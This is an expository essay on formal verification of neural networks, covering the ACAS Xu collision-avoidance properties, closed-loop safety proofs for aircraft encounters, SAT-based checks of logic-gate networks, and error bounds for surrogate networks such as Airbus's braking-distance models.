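These numbers cover a much narrower situation than the verbal description does. The aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second apart. A relative heading of π means that the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. Headings run from −π to π, so the property's range includes 3.12 but excludes −3.12, which is equally close to head-on. The property covers about one part in 40 million of the full range of all five inputs.

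In property 9, an intruder is near and the previous advisory was "weak right". The network must switch to "strong left" when:

2000 ≤ distance ≤ 7000, −0.4 ≤ bearing ≤ −0.14, −3.141592 ≤ relative heading ≤ −3.131592, 100 ≤ own speed ≤ 150, 0 ≤ intruder speed ≤ 150

Angles increase anticlockwise, so a negative bearing puts the intruder on the right, and the property requires a turn away from it.

The table gives the results Katz and colleagues report for all ten properties, with times converted to hours. Each time is the total for the networks on which the search finished.

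| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
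| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Near intruder, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
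| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, refuted 36 and left 5 unfinished. It often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs. It ran out of time on two properties, including property 7, which covers every distance, angle and speed.

Katz and colleagues responded differently to the two refuted properties. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may recommend another turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was at fault, which became clear only through a counterexample. For property 8, the counterexample was an input where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. The hand-written property alone could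 not show whether the network or the property was wrong, so the table served as the reference.

They also tested one network's robustness around five arbitrary input points. At one of them, changing the inputs by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, but changing them by at most 0.025 could not.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle to verifying these networks. By 2020 another verifier could settle each case of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes, though property 7 took it 1.7 hours. α,β-CROWN won the yearly competition from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), and it resolved all of the aircraft questions in 2026. But the ten properties cover only part of the table.

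### Running every case

A network whose inputs can take only finitely many values needs no special verifier. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) added a step before the network that rounds each measurement to the nearest value on the table's grid. They then ran the network on every grid point.

They could not get the original training data, which its owners were unable to release for regulatory reasons. Instead they adapted open-source software to generate a similar table, and trained a small and a large network for one of the combinations, with "weak right" as the previous advisory and five seconds until the loss of vertical separation. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each aircraft:

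32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 cases

The small network took 0.384 seconds to run on all of them, and the large one took 0.866 seconds. A program can then check the outputs for any number of properties, including agreement with the table. If the outputs come from the software that will run on the aircraft, the check also accounts for the computer's rounding instead of assuming exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard compared this method with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, on property 9 only. ReluVal took 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one. Running either network on the 60 relevant grid points took 0.002 seconds. Their paper gives the property's requirement as "strong left" in one place and "weak right" in another. The correct requirement is "strong left", as Katz and colleagues formally defined it.

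The figure of 60 is probably a little too low. A bearing of −0.4 lies within the property's range but rounds to −0.471, so a complete check must include that grid value. With three bearings, two drone speeds and three intruder speeds, there are 18 cases at each distance, so the total should be a multiple of 18, which 60 is not. Jia and Rinard seem to have counted only the grid points inside the range. This is easy to fix, since running the whole grid takes less than a second.

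ReluVal proves something different from Jia and Rinard's method. ReluVal checks infinitely many inputs of a continuous network, whereas Jia and Rinard changed the system by rounding its inputs, so only a finite number of cases remain. I think this is the better engineering choice if the aircraft can tolerate the rounding, and the original table already rounded to the nearest grid point. But rounding removes the smooth interpolation between grid points, which Julian and colleagues credit for some of the network's better results in simulated encounters.

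With the rounding step, a network is in effect a compressed copy of the table, and verifying it means decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. The small network picked the table's advisory in 96.87% of cases, disagreeing in about 27,000, and the large one picked it in 98.54%, disagreeing in about 12,600.

Are these errors? Each is a counterexample to the requirement that the network pick the table's advisory. But in many situations the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, as Julian and colleagues observed, and swapping them costs little. The percentage counts such a near-tie and a turn towards the intruder equally. It also gives every grid point the same weight, although some encounters are far more common than others. A more useful requirement would limit how much worse the network's choice may be according to the table. With the highest score as the best:

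max Q(s, a) − Q(s, chosen advisory) ≤ ε

This accepts harmless swaps and rejects serious ones, and checking it takes one subtraction per grid point. The user still has to choose ε, which the table doesn't provide.

Alternatively, the developers could store the exceptions in a list. A case number and an advisory fit into 3 bytes, so the small network's 27,000 exceptions would take up about 81 kilobytes, roughly twice the size of the network. Together, the network and the list would reproduce every advisory in that part of the table, though not every score.

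Running every case is practical here because the network has only five inputs, each with few values. The original table has about 2.7 million grid points for each of the 45 networks, and running them would take just over a second at the small network's speed. If the grid were ten times finer in every input, Jia and Rinard's test would grow 100,000-fold and take about 11 hours. The table would also have no entries for most of the new points.

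### Proofs between the grid points

Without the rounding step, a comparison with the table has to cover whole regions, and it must either handle or exclude the abrupt switches halfway between grid points. Irfan, Julian and colleagues excluded them in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They studied a prototype of ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, in which 50 networks occupying 792 kilobytes replace a 2-gigabyte table.

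Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes, so that the places where the advice changes fell between the boxes. They then used a verifier called Marabou to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in a box. If it found a counterexample, they cut the box into smaller pieces and checked those, down to pieces that span 5% of each input's range. Five networks cover cases where the table always gives "clear of conflict", so a constant can replace them. For the other 45, they checked a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all.

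For the median network, 99.66% of the tested volume was robust, meaning that the network gave the table's advisory everywhere in it. The worst network reached 67.03%. All 45 networks had counterexamples, which is unsurprising because they pick the wrong advisory at 5.6% of the table's own grid points. The percentages slightly understate robustness within the tested boxes, because one counterexample is enough to count a whole smallest piece as a failure. They probably overstate the networks' overall robustness, because the method excludes the boundaries, where a network is most likely to give the wrong advisory.

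*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* keeps the boundaries but relaxes the requirement there. It divides the inputs into cells with grid points at their corners. Anywhere in a cell, the network may return any advisory that the table gives at the cell's corners. In 87% of cells, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must return it. If some corners have "strong left" and others "weak left", either is acceptable, so the network may switch between them anywhere in the cell.

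The check covered 304,000 cells, with both speeds fixed and no vertical separation left. A fast, incomplete verifier ran first and took about 15 minutes. Slower tools then spent at least 48 hours on the remaining cells. The cells in which the paper's own networks failed take up about 4 kilobytes of memory, or roughly 170 cells at 24 bytes each. The proposed system stores the relevant part of the table for those cells. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls into one of them. If it does, the program uses the stored table instead of the network.

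This makes imperfect networks usable, because a counterexample only adds one more cell to look up. However, the guarantee covers only one pair of speeds. The paper argues that this pair is usually the worst case and that decisions at lower speeds are similar, but this is an assumption about the table that the proof does not cover. Checking all speeds would involve about 37 billion cells.

### Truth tables and logic gates

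The simplest decision tables have only zeros and ones in them. "Exclusive or", for example, returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it with two ReLUs:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

Checking the four rows of the truth table proves that the network is correct. The network outputs 1 at a = b = 0.5, but this isn't an error because the domain contains only zeros and ones. Unlike the collision table, a truth table needs no interpolation rule.

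The number of rows in the table doubles with each added binary input. Twenty inputs give about a million rows, which a computer can check quickly, but a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs and about 1.8 × 10^19 rows. Checking a network against a table that large requires reasoning about many rows at once. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can do this by searching for an input on which the network and a trusted circuit give different outputs.

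Networks built from logic gates suit SAT solvers particularly well. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) studies networks in which each unit applies one of the 16 possible logical operations to two bits. The wiring is random and fixed. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of the 16 operations, and afterwards it becomes a single gate. To classify an input, the network counts the ones in each label's block of outputs and picks the label with the highest count.

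Each gate translates exactly into a few logical clauses. For example, if c is "a and b", the clauses are "a or not c", "b or not c" and "c or not a or not b". The translation involves no decimal numbers, so it introduces no rounding error.

Kresse and colleagues used this to prove fairness for all pairs of inputs, not just for inputs near given examples. Their property requires that two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, get the same label whenever the network's confidence in the first person's label exceeds a threshold. Confidence is the winning label's share of all the ones in the output, so 90 ones out of 120 gives 0.75. For each network, they searched for the lowest threshold at which the property holds.

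The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each and classified people from five datasets about income, credit, law school and criminal justice. Within an eight-hour limit, the solver finished the fairness searches for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the German credit data, which has the most features. As a rough comparison, Kresse and colleagues cite earlier work on conventional networks of similar accuracy on two of these datasets, where a straightforward encoding gave an answer for only one network within three days.

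Kresse and colleagues also checked that at least one input reaches each fairness threshold they obtained, since otherwise the property would hold trivially. Some of their robustness proofs are trivial in this way. On one income dataset, no input reached the threshold when they allowed each number to change by four or five steps.

These networks are easier to verify than ordinary ones, but fairness and robustness are still partial specifications, and the credit data contain no rule for whom a bank should accept. The collision table contains the right answer for each of its grid points, so a logic-gate network trained on it could be tested more strictly, by having a solver search for any grid point where the network's advisory differs from the table's. Kresse and colleagues name controllers for physical systems as a next step.

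## Whether an accurate copy of the table is also safe

A network could give the table's advisory at every grid point and still steer a drone into another aircraft. Agreement with the table and the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested both concern one advisory at a time. But an encounter can last a minute or more, the network runs every second, and each turn the drone makes changes the network's next inputs.

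A series of advisories can therefore end in a collision even if each one is sensible when issued. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives an example from Vertical CAS, a simplified open-source system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Another aircraft is just above, so the network advises a descent. The pilot, still climbing on earlier advice, takes a few seconds to react and rises above the other aircraft. The network then advises a climb just as the pilot starts to descend. With a three-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer could not rule out a collision until they added ordinary code to block repeated reversals. They describe properties of a single network evaluation as "only sanity checks".

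### Adding the aircraft to the proof

Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network together with the physical system it steers, over many time steps. Besides the network, it needs a set of starting situations, a set of forbidden ones, and a model of how the aircraft move. The forbidden situations here are near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. A common model of a drone with speed v and heading θ is:

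dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u

The advisory sets the turn rate u, which is zero for "clear of conflict". With such a model, the network's inputs after the first second follow from the physics and the network's earlier outputs.

Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach on Horizontal CAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu that gives the same five advisories. They divided the possible situations into 74.1 million cells. For each cell, they used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give within it, then used the aircraft model to find every cell the encounter might reach one second later. They started with the intruder anywhere, 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and repeated the step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The set never included a near-collision, so the guarantee holds however long the encounter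 lasts. The network queries alone took 227 processor-hours.

The proof guarantees that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart only if the drone flies at exactly 200 feet per second, the intruder flies in a straight line at exactly 185, and the drone turns at exactly the rate assumed for each advisory. When Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the turn rates slightly, the reachable set included a near-collision, but this doesn't show that one can actually happen, because the cells overestimate where the aircraft can go. They also could not prove safety for two equally fast aircraft or with position errors of up to 5%.

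They then lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table's scores and trained new networks, which alert more often. The new networks passed even when both aircraft's turn rates could be off by 0.2 degrees per second.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to verify the 45 networks from the previous section over their full range of speeds, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the drone and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact compliance, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight. These conditions are much easier for the networks than those a real system faces.

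Their search works backwards from the near-collisions. They divide these into 1,267,200 pieces by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are also closing vertically. Each advisory fixes the turn, so they can compute exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier. For example, if the advisory was "strong right", the drone was pointing 3 degrees further left.

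Bak and Tran then check whether the network would have given that advisory. They round each situation to a grid before running the network, as Jia and Rinard did for single calls, so they have only finitely many cases to run. They discard the earlier situations in which the network gives a different advisory, and go back another second from the rest. If every path back ends before the aircraft are 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches that distance, they replay the encounter forwards without rounding. If the replay is harmless, they make the grid finer and search again.

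The first attempt found near-collisions in the original, unrounded networks, usually in under a minute. In one, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second comes up behind a drone flying at 114. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, but when the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the network turns the drone right and keeps it turning for nearly a minute, until they are 254 feet apart. By Bak and Tran's equations, a drone that held its course would have stayed more than 4,000 feet from the intruder.

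In another case, the network outputs a command to turn right as soon as a fast intruder comes into range. The slow drone turns until both aircraft are flying in nearly the same direction, and the intruder overtakes it at a distance of 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the turn can start earlier. That might help, but the short range can't be the whole explanation, because according to the same equations, a steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart.

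The system did better with faster drones. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe against intruders of any speed in the range. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. With the unrounded networks, they found a near-collision for a drone flying at 964 feet per second, just below that range, but it was marginal, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart.

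The proof for fast drones covers only the system with rounding, and it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. This gap is probably less serious than it sounds, because the search covers every position and heading. A similar encounter, shifted by half a second, would usually put the aircraft inside the zone during a check.

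When Bak and Tran used the speeds from the Horizontal CAS proof, 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. So whether the networks pass depends on the speeds in the domain. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, had verified safe behaviour in ten encounters, such as a tail chase and a head-on approach, each from a small set of starting positions. Their results don't conflict with Bak and Tran's, because ten small sets leave out almost all possible encounters.

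### What random simulation finds

Before any of these proofs, the networks' developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and found that the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 10,000. Engineers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

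Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under their ideal assumptions, for a fairer comparison with their own search. Batches averaged 17.07 near-collisions without vertical closing, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With vertical closing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none.

The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. With no vertical closing, every near-collision in the simulations involved an intruder faster than 927 feet per second and a drone slower than 453. The backward search found one near-collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second and another with a drone at 882.

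### The copying, the table or the property

The near-collision with the slow intruder suggests a fault in the copying. Late in that encounter, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and nothing in the network's design forces it to treat them alike. At that moment the network's advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right", and Bak and Tran consider this switch the likely cause of the near-collision. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same jump makes networks for horizontal advisories harder to train. They propose replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

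The table could also cause a failure, because its designers never required it to prevent every collision. They designed it to balance the risk of a collision against the number of unnecessary alerts. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an alert and 10,000 for a near-collision, and an alert would remove the risk entirely. The best policy is then to give no alert whenever the risk is below 1 in 10,000. But in closed-loop verification, a near-collision is a failure however unlikely it is.

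Bak and Tran's findings do not contradict any of Reluplex's proofs about the same networks. For example, a rule about what to do when an intruder is straight ahead does not cover the earlier advisories that led to that situation.

Running the original table from the same starting positions would help to distinguish these explanations. If the table kept the aircraft apart, errors in copying it would explain the near-collision. If the table also led to a near-collision, a perfect copy would not have prevented one. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so we can't tell from their study which explanation is right. They also tested an early prototype, and their results don't show that the current ACAS Xu standard is unsafe.

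Researchers can check a table and its copy against the same safety condition. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian et al., 2019) takes a condition developed earlier for tables and applies it to networks for Vertical CAS. An advisory is "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by switching to another advisory. If a safeable advisory exists, a system that always gives one when it can will prevent a collision.

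This condition expresses the physics as a property of a single network call, which an ordinary verifier can check. Reluplex found violations in 3,957 of 42,032 queries, most often where the network's advisory was "clear of conflict". A violation means that the network gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available, but a real encounter might never reach that situation.

### A network with no table behind it

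Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, studied a Boeing network that was not trained to copy a table. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. The network received a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and a reward for returning to the planned route. It had already been tested in flight, in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft.

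Liu and colleagues had no reference output to compare it with, so they wrote requirements. The most important was that the network should not let the distance shrink when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If β is the bearing to the intruder, ψ its heading relative to the controlled aircraft, and ω the turn made in one second, the distance changes at the rate:

v_int cos(β − ψ) − v_own cos(β − ω)

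If the speeds are equal and both angles in brackets are between 0 and 180 degrees, this is negative exactly when ω is greater than ψ. Marabou can therefore check the question about flight as a linear inequality. The network can command a turn of at most 3 degrees per second, so Liu and colleagues considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where its choice makes a difference. They found violations at every intruder angle they sampled, and suspect that training rarely covered these situations.

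They also wrote down the expected behaviour in six scenarios. For example, the aircraft should turn when an intruder approaches head-on, and should stay on course when the intruder is far away. The network met only one of the six. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the network always turns away from a close intruder flying in the same direction.

When an ACAS Xu network failed a property, engineers could use the table to tell whether the network or the property was wrong. For the Boeing network, they have to decide that themselves. But the separation requirement doesn't need a table, and it is closer to what a passenger cares about than the percentage of cases in which a network agrees with a table. Liu and colleagues did not trace whole encounters, so they don't show how often, if ever, a flight would reach the situations where the network fails.

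### Fidelity to the table and safety in flight

Christensen and colleagues make it their "primary functional requirement" that the system give the table's advisory at every grid point. They trained networks on the tables for Horizontal and Vertical CAS, ran every case, and stored in a list the cases where a network disagreed with its table. The Horizontal CAS networks match the table in 99.65% of cases on average, and the list corrects the rest, so the combined system matches the table completely. Correctness here means only agreement with the table, so if the table ever steers a drone towards an intruder, the system will too.

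A network can also be safe without copying the table exactly. The safety proof for Horizontal CAS requires only that the network's differences from the table never lead to a near-collision under the assumed conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer report that networks for this system give the table's advisory 97.9% of the time, but those networks receive the intruder's distance and bearing, while the proof is for a version that receives x and y coordinates.

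Fidelity and safety are most useful together. If someone proved that the table is safe in a closed loop, with each measurement rounded to the grid, the proof would also apply to a system that matched the table at every grid point, because the two would behave identically. The table's designers also penalised needless alerts, and an exact copy keeps the balance they chose between limiting alerts and preventing collisions. A safety property alone doesn't ensure this balance, because a drone that swerves constantly may never hit anything.

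Whether a network is well specified therefore depends on its purpose. The table meets all four conditions for a meaningful proof if the goal is to fit its 2 gigabytes into a small computer, but it fails the fourth if the goal is to keep the aircraft apart, because agreement with the table doesn't guarantee separation. The 500-foot and 100-foot limits specify separation just as precisely, but a proof that the aircraft keep to them also depends on assumptions about how pilots respond, how accurate the sensors are and how intruders fly.

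## Networks that approximate an expensive computation

The collision table lists its answers in advance, so a computer can run a network on every entry. Many other networks replace a slow program that computes each answer on request, such as a simulation of an aircraft braking on a runway. Such a network, called a surrogate, learns from examples of the program's answers and returns roughly the same result in a fraction of a second.

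If g is the slow program, or reference function, and f is the network, the natural specification is:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the domain

In principle, a surrogate for an expensive computation g is as well specified as a network that computes square roots, provided the user can name the domain and a tolerable error ε. But a verifier needs g as a formula, preferably a linear one, and a simulator is often thousands of lines of code with loops that run until some error is small enough. Each run gives the value of g at only one input.

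### From points to the whole domain

Points are enough if neither function changes too fast. Lay a grid with spacing h over the inputs, run both functions at every grid point, and call the largest difference e. Let L_f and L_g be the fastest rates at which f and g can change, measuring the distance between two inputs by the coordinate in which they differ most. Every input x then lies within h/2 of some grid point p. Moving from x to p changes f by at most L_f × h/2 and g by at most L_g × h/2, and at p the two functions differ by at most e. So for every x:

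|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L_f + L_g) × h/2

Suppose f estimates a braking distance and is off by at most 2 metres at each grid point. If f and the exact computation each change by at most 10 metres per unit of input and the grid spacing is 0.1, the error is at most 2 + 20 × 0.05 = 3 metres everywhere.

The drawback is the number of runs, which grows quickly with the number of inputs and the precision required. If each input goes from 0 to 1, a spacing of 0.1 needs 11 points per input, or 161,051 runs for five inputs. At an hour per run, that would take 18 years on one machine or about a week on a thousand. Twenty inputs need about 7 × 10^20 runs, which would take 21 million years at a million runs per second. Cutting the allowance for the gaps from 1 metre to 10 centimetres multiplies the runs for five inputs by about 65,000.

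We also need L_f and L_g for the argument. We can get a crude L_f by multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices. For the small network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), this gives 2, although the true rate of change never exceeds 1. A verifier can do better by bounding f directly on each grid cell.

The main obstacle is finding an upper bound on L_g. If g solves a well-understood equation, a mathematician may be able to derive one. If the code switches methods at some threshold, g may jump there, as the collision scores did, and then no finite L_g exists. Running g at many pairs of points and taking the steepest slope doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because g, like f, could have a narrow spike between the sampled points.

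*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) also uses sampling, but it uses the surrogate network to learn about a simulator. The reference function is the score that a driving simulation gives each scenario, and a small ReLU network imitates that score. Samples provide an estimate, λ, of the largest gap between the two. A verifier then proves a lower bound on the network's score, and subtracting λ gives an estimated lower bound on the simulator's score. If the network's score never falls below 5 and λ is 1, the simulator's score should never fall below 4. Because λ is a statistical estimate, the conclusion about the simulator is also statistical, even though the bound on the network is proven.

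### Braking distances

Underestimating an aircraft's braking distance may put it off the end of the runway, while overestimating it may cause a diversion. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) presents work at Airbus that therefore counts a surrogate as safe when f(x) ≥ g(x), where f is the surrogate and g is the computation it approximates. Airbus has tried to establish this both statistically and by formal proof.

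The statistical method treats g as a black box. Before correction, networks trained in the usual way under-estimated the distance in more than half of the test cases, because such training balances errors in both directions. The method corrects this by running the network and the function it approximates on a fresh random sample, here 181,000 inputs, and adding the largest under-estimate to every prediction. Ducoffe's bound then guarantees that the shifted network under-estimates on at most 4 in 10,000 inputs from the same distribution. There is a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the guarantee is false.

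Such numbers come from limiting the chance that a random sample misses every failure. If a shift is too small for more than a share ε of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs include no failure is less than (1 − ε)^n. With n = 181,000, setting this bound to one in a billion gives an ε of about 1.1 in 10,000. Ducoffe's figure is more conservative because it comes from a general inequality that holds for every possible shift at once.

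Shifting a surrogate makes it less accurate. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, which proposes the method, derives a training loss that accounts for the later shift. In Ducoffe's results, the mean squared error was between 5 and 6 before shifting and rose to 94 with the new loss and at least 112 without it.

The guarantee also depends on how often each kind of landing occurs, because it is an average over all landings. If one landing in 10,000 is on ice, a surrogate could under-estimate every icy landing, the kind that worries pilots, and still meet the bound of 4 in 10,000.

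The formal method has no such gap, but it needs a fact about the reference, which is that a faster aircraft takes longer to stop. Suppose the reference gives 900 metres at 60 metres per second and 930 metres at 61. Between those speeds it can't exceed 930, so the verifier only has to prove:

f(x) ≥ 930 for all x from 60 to 61

The property to check now contains a number instead of the slow program. With several inputs, that number is the program's output at the worst corner of each cell, for example the highest speed with the weakest headwind. If the network is also increasing, its lowest value in this cell is f(60), so comparing f(60) with 930 is enough and a verifier is unnecessary.

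This removes the need for L_g but not for the grid, since someone still has to run the reference at the corners. The proof also assumes that the reference is monotone. If the simulated aircraft braked harder above a certain speed, the distance could drop there and the assumption would be false.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) develops this approach and adds that an over-estimate and an under-estimate together give an interval that contains the true value. It also lists estimating a vehicle's remaining range and the load a structure can carry as applications. The network should under-estimate these quantities, because over-estimating them is the dangerous error.

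A proof that a network always over-estimates is of little use without a check on accuracy, because the same proof can be given for a network that always predicts an enormous distance. Making the proof possible can also greatly reduce accuracy. In Ducoffe's comparison, a monotone network trained on the worst-corner values had a root-mean-square error of 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network.

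Airbus's open-source library decomon places no restrictions on the network. It splits the input domain and bounds the network's output on each piece, without running the reference computation again. This gives lower and upper bounds on the network's error across the whole domain. If the network over-estimates by at least 40 metres on every input, engineers can subtract 40 metres from all its predictions and it will still never under-estimate.

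A network that always over-estimates the braking distance could still predict a shorter distance at a higher speed. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) use an exact solver to check the braking network for this error. Their method gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, and they offer the result as evidence for certification.

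### Stress in an aircraft's structure

Another Airbus surrogate predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 external loads. Airbus would like to plan maintenance from each aircraft's own flight history instead of assuming the worst for a whole fleet, but the full simulation is too slow for that. A grid over 216 inputs is infeasible, so Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, check local stability around 1,000 test points. When each load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress must change by at most 5%, or by at most 1 if its original magnitude was 10 or less.

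A quick search for counterexamples first refuted the property at 442 points. Bound propagation then proved it at 554 of the remaining 558, and an exact solver proved it at the last four. This sequence took about 17 seconds, while the exact solver alone took 267. Longer training didn't make the predictions more stable. A network trained for 500 passes through the data instead of two failed at 448 points.

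This property doesn't compare the network with the simulator, so a network could be stable and wrong at all 1,000 points. The simulator itself might not pass the test either. Suppose two loads contribute 100 and −80 to a stress of 20. Raising the first by 5% and shrinking the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%, so a perfect surrogate would fail. Some of the counterexamples may be of this kind, and running the simulator on both inputs of each one would show which. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits, and they acknowledge that their method covers a finite number of points and doesn't prove robustness over the whole input domain.

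### Indexes, controllers and power grids

Other reference functions have a structure that makes the comparison easier. A database keeps its records sorted by key, and an index gives the position of each key. A learned index is a small network that predicts the position, after which the database searches a window around the prediction. If the window reaches 100 places either way, the specification is:

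|f(k) − position of k| ≤ 100 for every stored key k

A program can check every stored key. Searches for keys that aren't in the database take slightly more work to check, because the window must include the place where the key would have been. That place is the same for every key between two stored neighbours, so one small query per gap is enough. But the specification changes with the data. After 101 insertions at the front of the list, even a record whose position the network predicted exactly lies outside its window. The database can then fall back on a wider search, so that a bad prediction makes the search slower but the result is still correct.

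Model predictive control steers a machine by repeated optimisation. At each step, the controller works out the best sequence of future actions under a model of the machine, carries out the first action, and starts again. This computation can be too slow for a fast machine with a small computer, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller.

Take a vehicle at position x that must stay within 1 metre of a centre line. Each step it can move by an amount u of at most 0.5, and a gust then pushes it by at most 0.3. A controller that looks one step ahead and minimises the distance from the line picks:

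g(x) = −x, limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5

From anywhere within 1 metre of the line, this brings the vehicle to within 0.5 metres before the gust. If the network's action differs from g(x) by at most 0.2, the vehicle ends the step within 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1 metre of the line, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The tolerance of 0.2 follows from the task.

Here g consists of three straight pieces, which ReLUs can reproduce exactly, so a verifier can bound f − g directly. The same is true in principle whenever the model and the limits are linear and the objective is quadratic. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially as the controller plans further ahead, and with a nonlinear model g may not consist of straight pieces.

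Grid operators solve a related problem called optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading equipment. Suppose a town needs d megawatts, between 0 and 100. A distant power station charges 20 per megawatt-hour but can send at most 60 megawatts down its line. A local one charges 50 and supplies the rest. If a network chooses the amount a(d) to take from the distant station, the safety requirements are:

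0 ≤ a(d) ≤ 60 and a(d) ≤ d

These conditions are linear and don't refer to the optimiser, so a verifier can check them without a reference function. They aren't enough, since a network that never uses the cheap station also satisfies them. To rule out such a network, we also need a bound on the cost. The hourly cost is 50d − 30a(d), and a(d) can't exceed 60 in any schedule, so at a demand of 100 every schedule costs at least 3,200. A network that takes 58 megawatts from the cheap station costs 3,260, so we can prove it is within 60 of the optimum without computing the optimum. This is a duality argument, and it also works for much larger linear problems. Real alternating-current grids obey nonlinear equations, so a schedule that is safe in a linear model may still overload a line.

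### When the equation is the specification

Many slow simulators solve partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature varies in space and time. For these, we can replace the simulator's output with the equation itself. The temperature u in a rod whose ends stay at zero obeys the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x²

Suppose a network v(x, t) claims to be the solution. Nobody may know u, but we can differentiate v and compute the residual, R = ∂v/∂t − κ ∂²v/∂x², which would be zero everywhere for a perfect solution. The residual acts like an unwanted source of heat. Diffusion only evens out the error that is already there, so if v is also zero at the ends:

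error at time t ≤ error at time 0 + ∫ size of R from 0 to t

Error and residual size here are root-mean-square values over a rod of length 1. If v starts within 0.001 of the true temperature and the residual never exceeds 0.002, the error after one unit of time is at most 0.003.

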